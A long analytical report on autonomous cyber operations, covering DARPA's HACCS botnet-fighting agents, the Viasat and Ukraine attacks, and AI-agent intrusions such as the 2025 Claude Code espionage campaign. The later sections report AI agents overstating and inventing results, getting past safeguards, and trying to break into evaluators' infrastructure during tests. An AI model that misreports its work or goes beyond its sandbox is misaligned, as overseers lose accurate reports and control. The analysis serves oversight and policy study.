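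An agent might have to enter a network through a flaw in one device, such as a smart-home hub, and move from there to an infected laptop, with only partial knowledge of the network or none. DARPA suggested that agents could learn to do this from recordings of human operators in exercises, or from the behavior of real intruders. On reaching the laptop, the agent would disable the malware. If it could not get into the laptop, it might use a neighboring device to block the malware's traffic. It would then shut itself down cleanly, and would do the same if it found no botnet in the network.

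Lateral movement makes the question of consent harder because, to clean one infected machine, an agent might break into uninfected ones that had never harmed anyone.

DARPA planned three phases of 16 months each, with these targets:

| Target | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's internet addresses characterized | 5% | 25% | 80% |
| Accuracy of detection and fingerprinting | 80% | 90% | 95% |
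| Exploits for known flaws | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Simulated network layouts in which agents work | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Agent code verified | 30% | 75% | 95% |
| Rules of operation | – | Formally specified | Formally verified |

A detector with 95 percent accuracy would still flag mostly clean networks if infections were rare. Suppose that one network in 1,000 contains a botnet device, and that the detector is right 95 percent of the time about infected and clean networks alike. Among a million networks, it would find 950 of the 1,000 infected ones and wrongly flag 49,950 clean ones, so about 98 percent of the flagged networks would be clean. The agents would break into almost 50,000 clean networks, find nothing, and leave.

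If "accuracy" instead means that 95 percent of flagged networks really are infected, only 5 in every 100 break-ins would be mistakes. When a bidder asked how DARPA would check the figure for the first phase, Keromytis said that strong proposals would include a convincing evaluation plan and that DARPA would use other data to validate the results.

### What the rules of operation could guarantee

Others had already released software to fight malware on strangers' machines. Keromytis listed the worms Welchia, Santy and Hajime as signs that the idea was feasible but "unreliable and unsafe". Welchia, released in 2003, removed the Blaster worm, installed Microsoft's patch and was programmed to delete itself on a set date. But its searches for new machines clogged many of the networks it was meant to help.

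DARPA's answer was to give each agent "rules of operation" that would define which networks and devices were off limits, how far the agent could move and when it had to stop. These rules resemble Ghanem's action envelope, except that DARPA wanted them in a mathematical form that a computer could check.

Several bidders asked what the rules would allow. One asked whether gray networks included critical infrastructure such as the electrical grid. Keromytis said they did, and left it to the rules whether and how an agent should act there. Another asked whether an agent could stay on a device to keep new infections out. It could if the rules allowed it, but only for a limited time. Leaving without fixing the flaw would expose the device to the next botnet, but staying would make the agent an implant in someone else's network. Keromytis also said that contractors should minimize side effects,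 such as cutting off a network's ordinary traffic, and measure any they could not avoid.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program obeys a stated rule. A test checks the program on some inputs, but a proof covers every input that its assumptions allow. A rule about medical equipment might read:

for every device d, if label(d) = medical, the agent sends no command to d

A proof could show that no path through the code breaks this rule. But the rule depends on the device's label, which comes from the fingerprinting. If the fingerprinting has mistaken a hospital's infusion pump for a camera, the agent can break into the pump without breaking the rule. DARPA evidently saw this problem, because it asked the fingerprinting teams how they would give agents the information they needed to follow the rules, and it asked for exploits that would be safe even on a misidentified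 device.

Proofs of this kind can be very valuable. In a DARPA keynote, Fisher (2025) reported that skilled attackers had failed to break into a platform that an earlier program had hardened with formal methods. Those engineers could study the platform they were protecting, but an agent in a gray network runs on equipment that its makers may never have seen. To prove anything about the agent, they have to assume how that equipment behaves, and they can be wrong, for example if an old controller freezes when it receives an unexpected message.

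The protection these proofs offer also depends on which 5 percent of the code remains unverified. They offer little if that code can send commands by itself, but mistakes in it may be harmless if a small, verified component has to check every command first.

Simulations could fill some of these gaps. If an agent worked in 10,000 randomly chosen layouts without disrupting any of them, statisticians could say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate was below about 3 in 10,000. A rate just under that limit could still mean up to 300 disruptions across a million real networks. The estimate also holds only if the simulated networks resemble the real ones, and simulations are likely to omit equipment that somebody installed 15 years ago and forgot.

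A safer rule would let agents act on a device only after confirming that doing so would be harmless. Like Stuxnet's target check, this rule would make doing nothing the default, but it would leave many infected devices alone. Attackers who learned the rule could also move their botnets into hospitals and power companies.

Software can move through an unfamiliar network much more easily now than in 2017. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes an AI-driven worm that spread by itself across a test network of Linux, Windows and smart devices. But nobody can yet prove much about what a language model will do, so an agent built on one would need a verified gatekeeper even more.

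### What DARPA built, and where the public record stops

DARPA received 30 bids, according to ExecutiveBiz's *DARPA awards autonomous cybersecurity research contracts to STR, Arizona State University*, which reported contracts of $8.7 million and $7.5 million for STR and Arizona State. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Kudu Dynamics joins DARPA trusted computing project to devise cyber security* (2018) lists three more companies, whose contracts total $21.7 million. The largest known contract went to Packet Forensics, a Virginia company. It started at $1.2 million, for technology to find botnets, and grew to $21.2 million, according to AFCEA's *Packet Forensics is Working on Countering Cyberadversary Systems with Autonomy for DARPA*. The six contracts total about $59 million.

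In September 2018, Defense One's *DARPA Wants to Find Botnets Before They Attack* reported that DARPA still eventually wanted a single system that could find, enter and neutralize infected devices "without any human involvement", and that the owners would never know. DARPA's own documents are less definite about secrecy. DARPA required the agents to work when owners were unaware, but Keromytis told bidders that stealth was not a main concern.

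Evidence about testing consists mostly of plans. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) scheduled tests of the agents in synthetic environments for fiscal year 2019, to be carried out with organizations that might later use them. For 2020 it planned to evaluate the agents' behavior in "contained environments". The last phase was to include a demonstration in a military exercise, and the 2017 briefing also allowed for tests "in real conditions as opportunities arise". In August 2020, Munoz's *DARPA sees 'rich space' for advanced AI in cyber operations* reported that the agency's acting director, Peter Highnam, said HACCS was making progress. In January 2021, DARPA awarded another $427,000 under the program's name to Trail of Bits, later the runner-up in the AI Cyber Challenge, according to SAM Daily's *Award Notice for Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary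 Systems (HACCS)* (2021).

The public record stops soon afterwards. DARPA's page now lists the program as complete but gives no results and doesn't say who, if anyone, received the system. There is no public evidence that the contractors met the final targets, that an agent ever entered a real gray network, or that any military command adopted the system. In November 2022, DARPA (2022) announced Constellation, an arrangement to move its research into Cyber Command's software more quickly. HACCS tools could have reached Cyber Command through Constellation, but there is no public evidence that they did.

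This silence is weak evidence of failure. The solicitation let DARPA bar contractors from publishing results without its permission, and an agency that had secretly entered networks in neutral countries would have good reasons not to announce it. DARPA does publicize some successes in this field, such as helping prosecutors, but that is much easier to admit than breaking into a neutral country's routers. Highnam (2021), in *Defense Innovation and Research*, told the Senate that another program had supplied information that contributed to the charges against the six GRU officers accused over NotPetya.

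Parts of HACCS could also be useful without the rest. DARPA had separate teams work on entry and movement, and left the "neutralization effects" to the contractor who would assemble the system. Someone who replaced that component could use the same agent to attack a device instead of cleaning it. The Army's later offensive agents would also need to enter networks and move through them.

### Consent and court orders

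At the 2017 briefing, a bidder asked whether DARPA was suggesting that true cyber defense required authority to conduct offensive operations. Keromytis replied that doctrine, operational authorities and the legal framework were "outside the technical scope of the effort". DARPA would hand the technology to partners who had the appropriate legal authority. Research agencies normally divide the work this way, but the legal questions affect the design. Contractors could not write complete rules of operation without knowing which countries the agents might enter, or whether anyone had to tell the owners.

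There is a reasonable case for acting without an owner's consent. The device may be attacking other people, the owner of a hijacked camera is often impossible to find, and carefully removing the malware leaves the camera working as before. But owners know things an agent does not, such as that a camera is monitoring a patient. An owner who never learns of the intrusion also cannot connect it with a fault that appears the next day, so the agent's operators may never hear about the damage they caused.

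US authorities have since removed malware from other people's devices under court orders. In April 2021 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted intruders' back doors from hundreds of American email servers. The FBI did not ask the owners first, though it tried to notify them afterwards. It used each back door to send the server a command to delete that back door, but did not repair the underlying flaw or look for other malware. Before a later operation on routers that Volt Typhoon had hijacked, the FBI tested its commands on the same models. Owners could reverse its protective changes by restarting the router.

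Like HACCS, these clean-ups went ahead without the owners' prior consent. But the judge knew what the command would do, and the software could not explore the network or choose another route. One approval can cover many devices when the action is the same on each, so scale alone is a poor reason to give an agent freedom to decide. In an operation announced in January 2025, the FBI deleted a Chinese hacking program from about 4,200 American computers by sending the program's own self-delete command.

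The limits of court orders help explain DARPA's interest in agents. Some malware does not accept removal commands from outsiders, and an American warrant gives no authority over a router in another country. Keromytis noted that most botnet devices were outside US jurisdiction. Foreign police can sometimes help, as French authorities did when they led the wider operation in the 2025 case. Autonomous agents would be most useful in countries that refuse to cooperate, but the governments of those countries would also be the most likely to treat an American agent on their citizens' devices as an attack.

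## Cyber operations in the wars in Ukraine and Iran: how fast they were in practice

On February 24, 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on an American-owned satellite network. Its customers included the Ukrainian military and households across Europe. DARPA, by contrast, wanted agents that could pass through neutral networks without disrupting them. The stages of the Russian attack lasted from 45 minutes to, by one estimate, more than a year.

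### The attack on Viasat

At about 5 p.m. local time on February 23, 2022, the hackers tried to log in to the remote-access system of a Turin management center for Viasat's KA-SAT network, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*. After several failed attempts, they got in and reached servers that showed how many modems were online. A few hours later, they reached a server that sent the modems software updates.

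According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), modems inside Ukraine then began flooding the network with traffic at 03:02 UTC, which made it hard for other modems to stay connected. When staff forced the hostile modems offline, others took their place. Starting at about 04:15, large numbers of modems across much of Europe dropped off the network over about 45 minutes. The hackers had used ordinary management commands to overwrite data that the modems needed to connect.

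The attack took 40,000 to 45,000 modems offline. If nearly all of them went offline in those 45 minutes, the network lost up to 1,000 a minute. NotPetya had spread several times faster inside Merck. When Mark Colaluca, Viasat's head of security, stopped the flood, the hackers switched to targeting particular terminals, most of them reportedly in Ukraine.

Viasat counted several thousand affected customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands in other European countries. The attack also disrupted 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Colaluca said Viasat had not known that a large wind farm depended on its service.

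Viasat largely stabilized the network within hours, but restoring the modems took much longer. A factory reset or, for some, an over-the-air update could fix them, but for many customers a replacement was quickest. By March 30 the company had shipped nearly 30,000 new modems. The United States and European governments blamed Russia on May 10, 75 days after the attack. Software that retaliated automatically on the first morning would have hit the Ukrainian customers' modems that were sending the flood of traffic.

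The Viasat attack probably did not help the invasion much. In March 2022 a Ukrainian official spoke of a "huge loss in communications" (Reuters, listed as a source in Steinbrecher, *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*). But Ukraine's security services later said that troops had switched to other channels (Maschmeyer, *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War*, 2024). The Carnegie Endowment considered it plausible but unconfirmed that the attack had weakened front-line communications.

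### Wipers and Microsoft's defense of Ukraine

Hours before the invasion, the group behind NotPetya launched a wiper, a program that destroys data, against 19 Ukrainian government bodies and infrastructure operators. Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022) counted attempts to use eight destructive programs against 48 organizations in the first four months of the war. The attackers confined these programs to particular Ukrainian networks, so none spread worldwide as NotPetya had. Some break-ins came a day or two before a military attack. For example, Microsoft saw a Russian group moving through a nuclear power company's network on March 2, and the Russian army attacked the company's largest plant the next day. Microsoft considers such cases coordinated, though some may be coincidences in a war with so many targets.

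Microsoft's analysts repeatedly wrote a signature for new malware within a few hours. A signature is a description that lets security software recognize a harmful program. The company then sent the new signature to computers across Ukraine, where the software could block the malware automatically. This was fast enough to protect later victims but usually too slow to protect the first ones.

In March 2022 Microsoft's software also stopped a wiper aimed at a shipping company in Lviv. Nobody had written a signature for the wiper, but a group of machine learning models blocked it the first time it appeared, "without any human intervention". This is a clear example of AI acting without approval in a war, but the models decided only whether to let one program run. If they had been wrong, an administrator could probably have restored the program with little harm.

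Ukraine's government delegated a broader power to Microsoft itself. The company had found that one feature of its security software, which stops untrusted programs from changing protected files, would limit the damage from wipers. Each organization's administrators would normally have had to turn it on, which was slow and could be dangerous under bombardment. Ukraine therefore used special legal measures to let Microsoft turn it on remotely, across the government and the rest of the country. The authorization covered one reversible setting, so the action envelope was fairly narrow, but it gave a foreign company control over a state's computers in wartime. Two writers with wartime experience in Ukraine warned in War on the Rocks that states must now ask private companies for permission to use capabilities they need for their defense, and that losing access during a war would be catastrophic.

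Microsoft has an obvious interest in this story, since it sells the products it credits, recommends moving government data to cloud services like its own, and had given Ukraine $239 million in aid. It also sees attacks best on machines that use its services. The company wrote that Ukraine's defenses had held far more often than they had failed, but it has also acknowledged that it cannot evaluate the broader strategic impact of Russia's operations. Its account of the individual measures is believable, but their importance is harder to judge, since Maschmeyer sees a strong case that Ukraine avoided worse attacks mainly because its own defenders had gained skill from nearly a decade of Russian hacking.

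One of Ukraine's most useful defenses was manual: moving government data abroad. Ukrainian law had required the government to keep its data on servers inside the country, but parliament changed the law on February 17, a week before the invasion. Officials and technology companies spent the next ten weeks moving the most important systems to foreign data centers. Russian missiles hit a government data center early in the war, and Microsoft credits the move with limiting the damage from both the missiles and the wipers.

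### What officials and reporters say about Iran and Venezuela

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Two days later General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command and Space Command had been the "first movers" and had disrupted Iranian communications and sensor networks, according to Nextgov's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026). The Record's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says* and Diálogo Américas (2026) reported the same remarks, so the three reports are one piece of evidence. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that Caine did not explain what Cyber Command had done. Some of the disruption was probably not hacking, because the Space Force also used electronic warfare against Iran, according to *New Details On How Space Force Has Waged Electronic Warfare Against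 Iran* (Trevithick, 2026).

*Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, a commentary from the London defense institute RUSI, gives more detail about the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The CIA had learned from a human source where Khamenei would be, and the United States and Israel changed the timing of the whole operation to match. Israel already had access to Iranian security and traffic cameras. Someone also disrupted the mobile phone towers near the compound to keep Khamenei's bodyguards from being warned. The disruption had to coincide with the strike, but the intelligence work behind the strike had taken years. RUSI cautioned that early reporting on the war was speculative at best.

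Iran's own operations in the first days are harder to assess. Internet access inside the country was limited, and sympathetic groups abroad claimed, mostly without confirmation, to have disrupted Israeli banking sites and government services in the Gulf. Jordan said it had stopped an attack from Iran on its strategic food reserve. The Pentagon says its initial operation ended on May 5, though other operations against Iran continued (LaPorta, *Military personnel told last month to stop calling Iran conflict*). Iranian hacking continued too. *Peace deal unlikely to stem Iran's hackers, US officials say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that American officials expected it to outlast a preliminary peace deal. *Iran's New Cyber Playbook Is to Create Real-World Havoc* (Political Wire, 2026) quoted a November Wall Street Journal article that described a new level of Iranian aggression.

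The American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026, is a more disputed case. Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) reported that President Trump said the lights of Caracas had gone out "due to a certain expertise we have". Unnamed officials then told The New York Times that cyberattacks had cut the power and disabled air defense radars, according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*. Fortune (2026) went further, saying that hackers caused the blackout without any bombing of power lines.

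But Brumfield found, in *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan*, that photographs and videos from Caracas show serious physical damage to at least three substations. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* adds that American forces may have used graphite bombs, which disable electrical grids, and that Venezuela's grid had been failing for years. According to the Times account examined in Goodin's *Why I’m withholding certainty that “precise” US cyber-op disrupted Venezuelan electricity* (2026), most residents lost power for only a few minutes, but some neighborhoods near the base where Maduro was seized went without it for three days. Hackers may have caused the short outage and bombs the long one. The officials also had a reason to emphasize the hacking, since a blackout that can be reversed within minutes sounds more humane than a bombed substation.

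Trump's and Caine's remarks are not detailed enough to show whether software chose any of the steps, and RUSI's two commentaries do not attribute any decision to AI. In both operations the cyber effects had to occur as aircraft arrived, so commanders had good reason to choose the timing themselves. RUSI considers it almost certain that the United States was inside Venezuelan networks before the raid.

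### The subversive trilemma

Political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* that these operations take so long to prepare because attackers have to trade off speed, intensity and control. Speed is the time from starting work on an operation to its effect. Intensity combines the severity of the harm to each target with the number of targets. Control is how well the attackers command the system they have broken into and the effects they produce through it.

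The trade-off arises because hackers secretly use systems that other people designed. They need time to learn how a system works, and if they hurry, they make mistakes or get caught. If they break into more machines, a victim is more likely to notice. To limit the damage to the right targets, they have to study the systems further. Maschmeyer concludes that attackers can maximize at most two of the three qualities, and that most operations are therefore too slow, too weak or too unreliable to make much difference.

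NotPetya took about six months to develop and got out of control. The same group then reworked much of NotPetya's code into BadRabbit, which had reversible encryption and spread only when someone clicked on a fake software update. BadRabbit took twelve months to develop and hit about 200 targets, with little lasting effect. By Maschmeyer's definition, NotPetya was only moderately fast, even though it could infect thousands of computers in seconds once released.

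The Viasat attack seems to fit the theory well. Maschmeyer estimates that it took more than a year to prepare, while most of the wipers Russia used at the same time took a few weeks at most. The attack was much more intense than those wipers and did far more damage outside Ukraine.

The preparation time is only an estimate. Colaluca said the hackers had "a deep understanding of how our network worked", which suggests long study, but the first login that Viasat has described was on the evening before the attack. In 2022 the company blamed a badly configured remote-access device, but in 2023 Colaluca said it still did not know how the hackers had first got in.

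The attack on Viasat may have hit German modems because the hackers were careless, not because they lost control. *Goodbye Cyberwar* (Maschmeyer and Dunn Cavelty, 2022) says the attack spread uncontrollably, but in Viasat's account the hackers sent commands to the modems from its management network. They were later able to single out particular terminals, so they could perhaps have spared the German ones. Careless attackers can cause this kind of damage no matter how long they prepare.

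Some later Russian operations were both quick and well controlled. In March 2022, after a month's preparation, hackers cut off more than 80 percent of the customers of UKRTelecom, a Ukrainian internet provider, for almost 24 hours. The attack caused no collateral damage. Maschmeyer explains that the hackers had the login details of an employee in occupied territory. An attack on the power grid that September took two months, but the hackers had been practicing on similar equipment for years. Missiles were hitting the grid at the same time, so nobody can tell whether the hackers cut any power.

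These explanations are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to disprove. Maschmeyer claims only that the trade-off holds under a given set of conditions, so a change in conditions can explain any exception. The theory's most important prediction for wars at machine speed is that extra speed reduces both intensity and control, but Maschmeyer acknowledged that none of the five operations in the original study tested this.

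### How far AI shortens the preparation

The main challenge to the theory was Healey's *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022), which argued that attacks that reach thousands of victims through one product could have greater strategic value than the theory allows. It also argued that AI might help attackers more than defenders, because few defenders could afford it. Maschmeyer replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that new technology might change the weight of each trade-off but was unlikely to remove them, because hacking would still depend on secretly exploiting someone else's system.

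Neither Maschmeyer nor Healey had much evidence about AI in 2022. Since then, DARPA's 2025 contest and this year's attacks by AI agents have shown that AI can speed up some of the work that Maschmeyer considers slow, such as finding flaws and trying another route when one is blocked. But Healey's point about cost is weaker now, because the contest systems were cheap enough for many defenders to run.

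How much time this saves depends on how much of the preparation AI can speed up. If an operation used to take a time T, and AI makes a share f of the work s times faster, the new time is

T × (1 − f + f/s)

Suppose a hypothetical attack takes 12 months to prepare. If AI does half of the work ten times faster, preparation falls to 6.6 months. If it does 90 percent of the work ten times faster, preparation falls to about 2.3 months. Nobody has published the real share of the work that AI could speed up for an attack like the one on Viasat. AI can speed up the search for flaws and the study of technical manuals. It helps less when the hackers must wait for an employee to log in, or when they can only learn how a system reacts by testing a copy of its equipment.

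AI could also improve control by helping attackers map networks, as Maschmeyer suggested in 2021. An agent inside Viasat's management servers could perhaps have sorted the modems by country in minutes and left those in Germany off the target list. This would considerably weaken the trade-off for attackers who want to avoid collateral damage, but not for those who don't care about it.

Faster preparation would also make commanders want faster approval of missions, even when the attack itself does not require machine speed. Operation Glowing Symphony took months to approve. If hackers could prepare a similar operation in a month, approval would become the slowest stage.

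### Where approving each action would have mattered

| Stage | Time | Effect of requiring a person's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the Viasat attack | More than a year, by Maschmeyer's estimate | Negligible |
| From the Turin login to the first flood of traffic | About 11 hours | Small for either side |
| Disabling most of the modems | About 45 minutes | None for one approved list; very large if needed for each modem |
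| Writing a signature for new malware | A few hours | None, since analysts already did this |
| Blocking the wiper in Lviv | Immediate | Possible loss of the company's data |
| Blaming Russia publicly | 75 days | None |

The Russian operators could have approved the commands to all 45,000 modems in a few minutes, either all at once or one country at a time. Approving each modem separately would have taken more than 62 hours, at five seconds per modem. A commander approving one country at a time would have had to decide explicitly to include Germany. That might have prevented most of the spillover, if the commander cared about it.

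Viasat's defenders had 11 hours to act after the login in Turin, so waiting for permission was not why they lost the network. The login followed several failed attempts, which a person could have reviewed or a simple rule could have blocked. Colaluca said slightly better security practices would probably have stopped the less sophisticated part of the attack. By 04:15 the staff were busy with the flood from Ukraine. Cutting off the management servers then might have saved some modems, but only if the hackers were still sending commands, and Viasat reported that the hackers had sent the commands to many modems at the same time.

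The wiper in Lviv is the case where waiting for approval would most likely have made things worse. If an analyst had taken two minutes to read the alert, the wiper could already have begun destroying files. The company could have avoided this by blocking every unfamiliar program until someone had checked it, but its staff would then have had to wait for approval whenever they installed or updated software.

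## The 2025 espionage campaign carried out mostly by Claude

The public accounts of the wars in Ukraine and Iran do not show whether AI agents chose any of the steps in a break-in. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the first detailed description of agents doing this for a state. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, the coding agent built on Anthropic's Claude model, to target about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. It spent ten days mapping the operation and banned the group's accounts as it found them.

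### What Claude did and what people decided

The operators chose the targets and built a framework that assigned tasks to several copies of Claude at once. The copies mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, moved between machines with stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. They also kept written records, so the work could resume days later or pass to another operator.

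Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each intrusion campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter summary. They approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of data to take and keep. Anthropic gave two examples of how long each side worked:

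| Stage | Claude's work | Human review | What Claude had done before the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | Mapped the target, found a flaw and tested an exploit for it |
| Taking data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | Logged in, created a hidden account, downloaded the data and sorted it |

In these examples, people did about 1 to 14 percent of the work, measured by time. But Anthropic can see only activity on Claude, so if the operators also worked by hand or with other tools, the human share of the whole campaign was larger than the company's estimate.

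Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made up results. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its claims, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### The sceptics' objections and later evidence

Many security specialists were unconvinced, and their main complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that let other organizations check for the same intruder. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without them, defenders could not tell whether they were victims too. Outsiders also could not check the attribution to China, and Anthropic's Klein told CyberScoop that he could not disclose all the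 evidence for it. A Chinese spokesman replied that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

The sceptics also noted that the group had relied on ordinary open-source tools, as Anthropic had reported. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quoted Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, who doubted that the attackers could get models to do what nobody else could. Murray thought Claude's false claims might explain why so few intrusions succeeded.

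Others questioned Anthropic's motives. The researcher Daniel Card called the report "a marketing stunt". In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic does sell the kind of AI it urged defenders to adopt, and it had to correct its summary the day after publication. The summary had claimed "thousands of requests per second", but the true peak was thousands of requests in total, often several per second. But LeCun's employer also had an interest in the debate, because it published open models. Anthropic also disclosed that its safeguards had failed and that its model had made up results, and a company would be unlikely to invent such failures for an advertisement.

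A different campaign produced the kind of evidence the sceptics wanted. Trend Micro, a security company, reported that hackers compromised six Mexican government bodies between December 27, 2025, and January 4, 2026, with an AI agent supporting them from the first break-in to lateral movement. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* identifies the agent as Claude. Leaked conversations revealed the details, and another report supplied indicators of compromise, which Trend Micro used to confirm that both described the same group.

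Palo Alto Networks documented an agent that failed at its first attempt, searched for known flaws in ten product families and switched to more promising ones on its own. That campaign did little damage.

Defense One's *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* reports that by July 2026 the security company Check Point had seen attackers use AI at every stage of an intrusion, though not yet with full autonomy. In most cases, the attackers' mistakes or the AI company's monitoring had revealed the model's role. Indicators from the 2025 campaign would have helped other victims find the intruders, but might therefore not have shown whether a person or Claude was giving the commands.

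One sceptic asked in 2025 why Chinese hackers would need an American model. Check Point's Sergey Shykevich said that hackers generally try American models first because they give better answers, and turn to Chinese ones when the American models' safeguards stop them.

The point about ordinary tools was correct, but it matters less than it seemed to because the main change is in who chooses the next technique. In June 2026 Anthropic reported 13,873 observations of malicious activity on its service, all of which fit the standard public catalogue of attack methods. But the catalogue had no entry for software that directs a whole attack and changes course without a person.

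These cases make it believable that Claude carried out most of the 2025 campaign, but they do not confirm the 80 to 90 percent figure, the number of victims or the link to the Chinese state.

### The attack on Taiwan

On August 13, 2026, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs announced that hackers had attacked government agencies in July using both manual work and AI agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source program. The ministry said the attack came from overseas and the agencies had dealt with it, but did not mention China (Blanchard and Satter, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*).

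A day earlier, the Israeli company Dream had published a more dramatic account of an attack on an unnamed Asian government, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. Dream said it had recovered the attackers' entire workspace, an archive of about 1,400 files. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that up to eight agents worked in parallel, in 12 waves over about four days in early July, and mapped 21 connected government systems. They compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records before the attackers moved on to the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). Dream blamed no particular group but noted that the operation's internal messages were in simplified Chinese, the script used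 in mainland China. This suggests a link to the mainland, though an attacker could easily fake it.

People disagree about how much the agents did alone. Paganini (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*, wrote that the attack looked like the first fully autonomous hacking operation against a government. The ministry called the approach a hybrid. Cris Thomas, a researcher at the security company Semgrep, told Reuters that a capable operator must have chosen the target and set the objective. All three could be partly right if the agents ran each wave alone and people gave new instructions between waves. Dream's files might settle this, but the company declined to share them with Reuters.

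Taiwan's cyber security institute began sending warnings on July 20, about two weeks after the attack that Dream described. If the ministry and Dream are describing the same attack, the agents had finished before the warnings started. Faster approval of countermeasures would not have helped much unless someone had also noticed the attack sooner.

### What AI models could do by late 2026

According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report still found that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people. Newer models have made that finding out of date, at least in tests. In May 2026 AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts.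 It was also the first model to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did well on harder tests later in the year. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on real software and hardware, in which the testers had planted no flaws. The model solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system, a browser component and an up-to-date mobile device.

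In a second test, the model had to carry out whole operations and recover when a step failed. It succeeded 59 percent of the time on average, compared with 27 percent for its predecessor. A 2025 model, GPT-5.2 Codex, had scored zero on the same test, according to Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, a paper from the US Army's cyber research institute.

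GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's hardest challenges and did not break into any fully hardened target. Its success rate at evading defenses was 52 percent, almost the same as its predecessor's 51 percent. The evasion result is probably the most important one for a group like Volt Typhoon, which needs to stay hidden for years.

Simulated networks also tend to be easier than real ones. In July 2026 AISI noted that its simulated networks had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue that tests now need live opponents because simpler settings have become too easy for the models. AISI got better evidence of practical ability when it had models examine its own research platform. For less than £150, one model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user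 could reach other users' data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

Anthropic could disrupt the 2025 campaign because the group was using its service. If a state runs a downloaded model on its own computers, no AI company can watch the attack or cut off the attackers' access. Models that anyone can download are also catching up with closed ones. AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. They may take longer to match the latest advances in closed models.

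### Whether the approvals were informed

In the 2025 campaign, people decided when to proceed to the next stage and left most of the work between those decisions to Claude. Operation Glowing Symphony divided the work in a similar way, but its human operators knew the ISIS accounts well and could tell their commanders what they had seen. The people who approved Claude's next stage relied mainly on a report Claude had written.

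Some of the approvals also came late. In Anthropic's first example, Claude had tested its exploit before anyone approved exploitation. In the second, it had already created a hidden account and downloaded the data when a person approved what to take, so that person was really deciding what to keep. Late approval would matter far more to a commander whose orders allowed only reconnaissance than to a spy who wants everything.

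A reviewer could not have checked the work step by step. At one request every ten seconds, Claude would make 1,440 requests in four hours, and a ten-minute review would allow about 0.4 seconds for each. Its peak rate was far higher. The reviewer had to trust the summary or test a few of its claims.

Some false claims are easy to catch, such as a password that fails as soon as someone tries it. Omissions are more dangerous because nothing prompts the reviewer to look for them. If an agent misses that a server also dispatches ambulances, its report will describe an ordinary server. Claude's reports in 2025 ranked findings by their value as intelligence, which was what the operators wanted to know. Pentagon lawyers ask other questions, such as who else uses a machine and what will happen to civilians. Answering them would require a different report, preferably from a different source.

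A report of success may also leave out how the agent succeeded. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations in 2026. In one case, described in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, a setup error had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing infrastructure. An officer who read only "task complete" after a similar operation would not know that the agent had entered someone else's network along the way.

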